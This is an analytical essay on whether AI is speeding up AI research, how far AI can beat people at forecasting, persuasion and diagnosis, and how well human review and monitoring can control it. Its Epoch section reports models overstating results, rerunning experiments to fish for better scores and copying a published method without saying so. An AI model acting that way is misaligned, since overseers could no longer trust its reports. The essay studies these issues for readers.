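METR has the most detailed evidence. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

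That interval understates the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for this guess because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

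If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study. Overall progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

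$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiments}},$$

so going three times as fast with the same experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra adds something for the fact that the easiest ideas go first, and arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff reported a similar number, about twelve times, in informal polls.

Tadepalli finds these numbers hard to believe. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to have current models instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already gave. Still, the gap between 1.3 and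 12 is very large, and people are bad at estimating how much time a tool saves them.

Tadepalli suggests that more experiments explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive would naturally give them more chips.

Another explanation doesn't depend on AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, since they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, and the cause may have been the same benefit from reinforcement learning. If so, the doubling was a single jump, and there is no reason to expect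 another one soon.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that the feedback loop will then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any large gain from extra labour, but the shortage could still start to limit gains later.

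METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, mostly ones with clear answers. It shows that Anthropic's models are improving quickly where answers are checkable, with no sign of a ceiling there. The index's main limitation as evidence about a ceiling is that hardly any of the benchmarks test judgement and taste, so it can't show whether these are improving at the same rate.

### Google DeepMind's result and OpenAI's pretraining record

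In the same month, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work, although AI was automating some parts, in its safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind credited the model's unusually good results to more computing power and organisational investment.

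Tadepalli sees DeepMind's recent success as evidence that AI's help isn't yet decisive. If it were, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead, but DeepMind has caught up a good deal in public releases. But by the end of November, the company's account had changed. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may refer to different months or different models. Either way, October's finding describes how DeepMind was using AI at the time, so it is weak evidence about how much AI could eventually contribute.

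Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the prediction error, or loss, of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that ordinary human work could explain this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had saved up, and then used computing power that it hadn't been able to use before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but it is the obvious explanation to rule out before crediting AI.

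The loss figures are also relevant to Patel's claim that prediction is a good measurable target for general ability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend while two broad capability indexes did not break from theirs. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. Whatever the reason, a large improvement in loss, the most measurable target in AI research, hasn't yet produced an equally large improvement on those indexes.

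### Can AI invent a training method?

Epoch AI tested the bridge argument more directly by asking models to make a discovery that people had already made (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper on it. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, without internet access, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method.

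On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, although the model claimed that it had. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. This matters for automation because a person has to check everything that an AI researcher like this reports.

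Newer models did better, mainly because they had already learned about the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published technique, without saying so. Fable 5 couldn't match the original result even when Epoch gave it the full text of the paper. So the models had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

This is a problem for Patel's argument, because the target was measurable and the models still failed. But the failure is only weak evidence of a limit on what AI can do. Epoch compared the models with one successful paper chosen after the fact, and most human researchers with the same resources probably wouldn't have invented the technique either. The two models were also several months old when Epoch published the results, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have.

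A test with human competitors had more favourable results. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They gave the experts and AI models eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer did all the coding. Each had 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers compared how many of those hours each participant needed to reach a given score.

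Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach some score, the model would typically need about 17. Thinking time didn't count towards these hours, so the model's advantage came from choosing more informative experiments or learning more from them, not from typing faster. This is evidence that AI can exceed the best human experts at a skill where many people had expected humans to stay ahead for longer.

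The result has two limits. First, Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that give quick, clear feedback, so they tested taste only on checkable tasks. Second, the models' recent surge was in how efficiently they reach good answers. That efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has kept doubling only about every 14.6 months.

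### Judging what is worth doing

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI can judge which AI safety projects are worth pursuing before anyone runs an experiment. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals, which experienced safety researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then change their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident about which was better. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

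Sarah Wang repeated the test in November and reported, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. These models are better than their predecessors at most other things, but that progress doesn't seem to have carried over to this test, where there is no sign of the rapid improvement that models have shown in mathematics. With only 92 pairs, the apparent decline from 60% to 50% could be chance. A score of 60% is about 55 pairs, and somebody tossing a coin would get at least that many right about 4% of the time.

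The test may also have given the researchers and the model too little opportunity to form considered opinions. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimates that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and notes that the model used very little text to reason and couldn't search the web.

A deeper problem is that *TASTE* counts agreement with people as success. If a model preferred one proposal because it detected a flaw in the other that every researcher had missed, it would lose a point. So the test can show models falling short of human judgement but not exceeding it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what people published in 2026, so even a brilliant idea would have counted as a miss if nobody published it that year.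 The models matched the broad directions that people took but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

To find out whether AI's judgement is better than people's, someone would have to carry out both the projects the AI preferred and the ones people preferred, and see which turned out better. In AI research that can take a few days on one processor, so Jaffe and Sherburn could do it. For a research programme in AI safety or political science it might take years, and the model under test would be obsolete before the results came in.

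## Tasks where better thinking may gain little

No mind, however capable, can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. A careful ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. In both cases, the task limits how well anyone can do. If a lot of important work is like this, AI could become much better at thinking than people and still get only slightly better results.

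### Why games may mislead

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their April 2025 essay for Knight Columbia that games give people the wrong idea of how far AI can outperform them, because few real-world tasks reward speed as much as chess does. A person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. When other work needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people stay in charge of the rest.

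In many other areas, they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning error that remains because events are partly random, and they think people are already close to that limit. For example, they predict that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Both predictions could be proven wrong, which makes them unusually useful in this debate, and part of the pair's case that people can stay in control of AI depends on them.

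Speed only partly explains why machines win at games, since AlphaGo Zero's network played at about a professional level without any search. Chess and Go also involve no luck and no hidden information. Every loss comes from somebody's mistake, so a better player gains by making fewer of them. Elections do involve luck and hidden information, so a campaign manager can lose one without making a mistake.

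*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, points to tasks outside games where speed wasn't the obstacle. People had been stuck at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein shapes until AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, reached about 90%. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are another example. So a long plateau in human performance doesn't show that a task has no room for improvement. But elections and wars may involve much more chance than these tasks, since a given protein usually folds the same way every time and a theorem is either true or false.

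### What irreducible error means

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. If you give an event a probability $q$, your score is $(1-q)^2$ if it happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that an event's true chance is $p$. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$. The other term, $p(1-p)$, is the irreducible error. If the true chance is 70%, the best possible expected score is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. A forecaster who says 80% can expect 0.22, so perfect judgement would improve the score by only 0.01.

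The improvement would also be hard to notice. The event happens 70% of the time, and whenever it does, the forecaster who said 80% gets a better score than the one who correctly said 70%. It would take about 320 such questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to exceed the usual margin of error.

The weakness of the argument is that "true chance" depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose one forecaster gives governing parties a 70% chance of re-election because 70% of them win. Another has excellent polls, which put the chance at 95% in half of the elections and 45% in the other half. The average is still 70%, but the second forecaster's best expected score is

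$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 \times 0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.45 \times 0.55) \approx 0.15.$$

The polls have removed more than a quarter of the error that the first forecaster would have called irreducible. A better theory can also remove such error, even without new data. Eclipses, for example, must have seemed random to people who had seen many of them but didn't know the pattern.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, show how much information matters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares market prices for the same 3,175 questions at two times, ten days apart. Treated as forecasts, the earlier prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the later ones 0.0767, which is about 9% better. The improvement didn't require better thinking, because some of the uncertainty had gone away in those ten days.

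Even a cleverer forecaster may find it hard to keep lowering the error, because in some systems small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements ten times as precise extend the forecast by less than a week. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that the limit is fixed, they could still be right that AI will struggle to get far below it. The only way to find out is to compare AI with very good human forecasters.

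### AI against the superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions in the 1980s and found that the experts were barely better than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He later found people who were consistently much better, whom he called superforecasters. The experts' poor results therefore did not mean that politics was almost pure luck. Much of their error was reducible, and better human forecasters were enough to reduce it.

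ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, compares superforecasters with AI. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model. The institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026, but in July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with one from Cassi AI in front.

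ForecastBench now reports an index, which is 100 times one minus the square root of the Brier score, adjusted for how hard the questions were. Harford gives the figures as of October:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

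Harford says that even an ordinary person's forecasts are much closer to those of a dart-throwing chimp than to perfection. But nobody knows how much of the gap between 68.9 and 100 anyone can close. AI has almost nothing left to gain if the limit is 70, whereas superforecasters are still far from the limit if it is 85.

The comparison is seriously flawed because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while AI systems are answering different questions today, so the institute has to estimate which set was harder. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. These objections are fair, even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was also mostly about teams.

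Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, where AI can look up and process far more history than a person. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are supposed to need more judgement. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) still showed the superforecasters leading on this second half by 80.3 to 75.8. Cassi's system has since passed them on these questions too.

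Forecasters also see a recent market price for each of these questions, so an AI could do well by copying it. Good Judgment notes that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price would have. After allowing for the number of entries tested, none clearly beat the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would pass an ordinary significance test if it were the only entry tested. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right".

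The benchmark's own simple models averaged 51.5 on market questions without the market price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. These models couldn't search the news, so the result is little evidence about Cassi's system, which does search it. But it shows that a language model's general intelligence isn't much use for forecasting current events without information about what is happening.

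### Live tournaments

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a better test, because its professional forecasters, the "Pros", answer the same new questions as the bots at about the same time, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten Pros and compares them with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots. A negative score means that the bots did worse. The results are in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

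| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic. On yes-or-no questions, −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it. A score of −0.26 means about 99.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Metaculus gives more detail for the spring, when the two teams shared 99 questions. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been somewhat worse than the Pros or slightly better.

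Individually, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot in the spring, and four of them did in the summer. Bots seem to gain more from being combined, but only with other good bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest, for the first time. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. But a Cup has about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so the winner needs luck as well as skill. Together, the tournaments suggest that the best AI systems and the best people are now about equally good at forecasting.

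On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction still stands, because AI has no meaningful lead over trained human teams. The tournaments are an imperfect test, since many questions are about things like Tesla's deliveries rather than geopolitics. But the prediction is closer to failing than ever, because the Pros went from a large lead to no measurable lead within about a year.

Whether AI keeps improving after the tie will be more informative than the tie itself. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander calls prediction a "great test case". If AI reaches the top human level and stops, that level may be special, at least on this task. If it keeps improving, we should expect the same of other skills. He thinks the answer should be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two. A levelling-off would be ambiguous,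 though, because AI and the best human forecasters might both have reached the limit of what anyone can predict from public information. That would leave open how well AI could do on tasks that involve less chance.

### Claims about profits

At a conference, the founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but they were describing their own products, with no published trading records, and founders whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it.

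Even if every figure is right, profit is a poor measure of judgement, because speed and volume can produce results that look like superhuman foresight. Turning $35 into $2 million takes about sixteen doublings, and a bot can achieve them by checking hundreds of small markets a week for pricing mistakes. A person might spot the same mistakes but would need hours for each one. When Alexander asked whether the $2 million could grow by the same factor again, the founder said no, because his AI had already made the easy trades.

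In one public result from finance, a bot beat all the human entrants in a Metaculus tournament on financial questions. The bot was entered by Preseen, the company whose founder reported the Kalshi winnings. But a Financial Times test of interest-rate forecasts found that an AI system only matched the market, partly because it relied on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on those decisions. In September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. Rates were cut, but on a single question the difference between 100% and 90% is a Brier score of 0.01, and an overconfident forecaster will often look just as good.

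### Research, judgement and the room that is left

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, used to think that language models were poorly suited to forecasting. De Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains why he changed his mind. He still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but he now thinks judgement matters less than he had assumed, because people often use it as a shortcut when proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board.

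Alexander's own trial was similar. He asked one company's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. If all three are about right, AI did not improve the forecast, but it made forecasts cheap enough for someone reading the news to order one.

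So far, forecasting fits the multiplying view well. But more research can lower the floor on forecasting error, as the polls did in the election example, so a diligent AI could eventually produce forecasts that no human team can match. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't clear how much their prediction should allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration. If AI pulls ahead only because it reads everything, they could say that it has overcome a lack of time and not a limit on human thinking, though the difference won't matter much to someone who needs the forecast.

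They also let the human team use tools. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, mentions an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. But a language model hardly counts as a simple automated tool. If the humans can use any AI, they can copy its forecasts, and it can outperform them only when they make those forecasts worse. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Garry Kasparov still argued in 2017 that a person with a chess program could beat the program alone, years after people had stopped adding anything to the program's play.

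There is better evidence that human forecasters haven't reached the limit everywhere. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. This summer they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, in 2026. A 5% event sometimes happens, but chance should produce errors in both directions, so if forecasters are wrong in the same direction every year, some of their error could be reduced. Alexander says that AI experts have done better than superforecasters on these questions.

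Decision makers also need to know what would change if they chose one policy over another, which is harder to forecast than who will win an election. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Researchers there told Alexander that AI is probably still behind superforecasters on these questions. They are now testing AI on a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody can do that with an election, so even a very good forecaster of policy effects would have trouble proving its skill.

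### Persuasion

Persuasion is limited in a different way. If someone has good reasons not to do something, there may be no argument that would change their mind, however clever the persuader is. That is roughly why Narayanan and Kapoor limit their prediction to acts against a person's own interest. They complain that in many tests, people lose nothing by being persuaded. In one, the most a participant could lose was a £20 bonus, which went to charity, and people often give to charity willingly.

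Most of the large experiments published since their essay have the same limitation. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where there was a difference. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. The participants were only reporting their opinions on topics like school uniforms, so changing their minds had no practical consequences for them.

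In a much larger study, also published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. On average, the conversations moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive set-up moved them by about 16. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but in the most persuasive set-up nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate. The study shows that developers can make AI considerably more persuasive, but not that AI persuades better than people, because it included no human persuaders for comparison.

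Another 2025 study tested AI persuasion during real election campaigns. Among 2,306 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Donald Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles produced shifts of about 10 points. These are large effects for a short political conversation. But you can't say that someone who changes their opinion of a candidate is acting against their own interest unless you already know which candidate would be better for them.

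An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues comes closest to the prediction. They recruited 1,242 people, some of whom took a quiz with a bonus for accuracy while a persuader chatted with them. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could also earn a bonus for succeeding. When the persuader had to argue for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it about 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. Wrong answers lost them potential earnings, so Claude was better than the human persuaders at getting people to act against their own interest.

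Narayanan and Kapoor could still point out that the quiz takers were misled about a fact and didn't know they were harming themselves. The amounts were also small, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants, whereas the prediction concerns trained people. An experienced salesman or con artist would be a tougher opponent. But real fraud also works by misleading people about the facts, so excluding deception altogether would be odd. The result counts against the prediction, though a study with a quiz bonus at stake can't settle whether AI could talk people out of their savings.

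*AI is Not Normal Technology* also mentions suicides linked to chatbots. These cases are a serious reason to worry about vulnerable users. But it is hard to know what part a chatbot played in any one death, and the cases don't show whether a person would have had more or less influence in the same conversations. Researchers can't ethically run the experiment that would settle this, so better evidence will probably have to come from records of fraud.

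An AI could do a lot of harm with only ordinary powers of persuasion. Suppose a con artist succeeds with one person in a thousand and has time for a thousand conversations a year. An AI with the same skill that held ten million conversations would find 10,000 victims. A limit on how persuasive anyone can be would cap the success rate, but not the number of attempts.

### Medical diagnosis

Diagnosis also involves uncertainty, yet AI already has a large measured lead in it. In a study Microsoft published in Science in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, deciding which questions to ask and which tests to order before naming the disease. The physicians could use reference materials.

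| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Irreducible error can't explain the physicians' results, because the AI diagnosed far more of the same cases correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor made no prediction about diagnosis, but they expected AI to greatly outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks. Judging by these cases, diagnosis looks like one of those tasks.

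The choice of cases helps explain why there was so much room for improvement. Journals publish difficult cases after somebody has worked out the answer, so the information needed to find it usually exists. Many patients have symptoms that no test ever explains. Including them would lower everyone's score and might narrow the gap, because nobody can diagnose a disease without enough evidence to identify it.

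The hard cases also favor broad knowledge, because they can involve rare diseases from any specialty and few generalists will have seen many of them. In a hospital, a generalist who was stuck would call a specialist. Comparing AI with a team of specialists would be a much better test of whether it can outperform the best human diagnosis, rather than just know more fields than one doctor can.

A simulated patient leaves out much of what makes medicine difficult. Real patients forget things, hide their drinking or describe a pain badly. A doctor may notice that someone is struggling to breathe before anyone speaks, and sometimes has to begin treatment before the test results arrive. Physicians may be at a disadvantage when a case consists only of written questions and answers, which is how language models normally work. This may partly explain why physicians got fewer than half of the more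 typical cases right.

Good results on prepared cases have misled hospitals before. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. MAI-DxO works very differently and may not have this flaw, but only a trial with real patients can show how much of its lead would remain in practice.

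A trial comparing an AI's diagnoses with doctors' should also measure whether patients get better, because the AI could be more accurate by the same margin whether or not its diagnoses help them. Correctly diagnosing ten bacterial infections that doctors would have missed could save the patients' lives, while correctly naming ten viruses that will clear up without treatment does almost nothing for the people who have them.

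## Whether people using AI can keep up with it and control it

A doctor who supervises a diagnostic AI has to decide when to overrule it. If the AI is right far more often than the doctor, many of the doctor's corrections will be mistakes, but a doctor who never overrules the AI isn't supervising it. The same problem arises whenever people are responsible for a system that does the job better than they do. How well people can control AI therefore depends partly on how far it can outthink them.

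In their Knight Columbia essay, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a large gap to develop between AI and people who use it. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. They argue that if AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who have its help, controlling it is a much more manageable problem.

### Capability and power

Their argument depends on separating capability from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. Stockfish plays chess far better than any person but can only choose moves. An intern with the administrator's password may have little skill but can delete a company's records.

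Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about AI as having two steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems more power and people then lose control of them. They accept that capability will probably keep growing, so people have to prevent one of these steps. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they rely mainly on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend so that even a very powerful system wouldn't act against them. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of alignment and want to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

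Most of the methods people use to control AI come from ordinary engineering. Auditors test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software tracks it in use and alerts a person when something looks wrong. Access restrictions give it only the permissions its task requires. For example, an accounting agent might read invoices and pay small bills, but need a manager's approval for anything above $1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. The accounting agent, for instance, would have the same payment limit even if it became more capable.

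But the manager can raise that limit, and probably will after a year without mistakes. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads, even if others are careful. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this use mostly bypassed their institutions. Capable systems can therefore gain power simply because people find them useful and give them more to do.

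### People with AI against AI alone

As with forecasting, people can match an AI by copying its answers, so the claim that AI won't outperform people who use AI could be true of any AI, however superhuman. That claim is reassuring about control only if people do more than accept the AI's answers.

People could once improve on a chess program's play by working with it, but programs have since become too strong for even skilled partners to add much. In 1998, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had won 4–0 without computers a month earlier, because the computers kept both players from making the kind of mistakes he usually punished. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers. Kasparov credited their success to how well they worked with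 the machines.

Results outside chess are more mixed. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The first two rows below come from their review. The third gives median diagnostic reasoning scores from a trial of 50 doctors by Ethan Goh and colleagues, in which the doctors without AI could use conventional reference materials.

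| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written medical cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

In the review, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who know birds can often tell when the AI has misidentified one, but people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's verdicts to reject.

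The doctors' result may partly reflect their lack of training in how to question the model. In a later trial of treatment decisions, with 92 doctors, those who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who didn't, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. This suggests that people can learn to use the AI without lowering its performance, but the doctors in this trial still didn't measurably improve on it.

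A simple calculation shows why a useful partner can become a hindrance. Suppose that the AI is right with probability $a$. A reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers but also spoils a share $e$ of its right ones. Together they are right with probability

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)c.$$

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones raises its accuracy to 86%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer lowers its accuracy to about 93%, because the AI makes so few mistakes that the reviewer spoils more answers than they correct. The experiments above used models from 2024 or earlier, so people probably add less now on tasks where AI has improved a great deal since then.

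### Contributing or only approving

An average score can understate the reviewer's value, because some mistakes matter much more than others. In 1,000 decisions with the better AI, the reviewer changes about 48 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 25 wrong ones. The review is still worthwhile if the AI's mistakes could kill patients and the reviewer's mistakes only lead to an extra blood test. To keep control of the AI, the person has to catch the dangerous errors, even if that makes decisions slower or less accurate overall.

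People also contribute when they know something the AI doesn't, such as what a patient is afraid of or why a customer left. They can notice when a result misses the point, as Mollick did when Claude's first version of Auden's course was joyless, and they can decide what the work is for. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their work specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They compare this to factories, where people once did manual labour and now largely supervise machines.

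Choosing the goal gives people only partial control, though. Someone who asks an AI for a new drug can specify the disease, but may have to rely on the AI's judgement about which chemical to make. People can still control what happens next if trials can reveal the drug's important dangers, but otherwise approving it mostly means trusting the AI.

Checking every decision an AI makes is rarely practical. If a company ran 1,000 copies of an AI, each taking one important action a minute, and each review took two minutes, it would need 2,000 reviewers on duty at all times. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a system that requires a person to check every decision turns the reviewer into a "rubber stamp" or gets "outcompeted by a less safe solution".

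Monitoring needs far fewer people. If software flags one action in a thousand, two reviewers can keep up. But suppose only one action in a million is harmful, and the software flags every harmful one. The reviewers would see about 1,440 flagged actions a day, of which one or two would be harmful. Someone who approved all of them without looking would be right 99.9% of the time, so staying alert would be very hard, and the reviewers could end up doing little more than approving.

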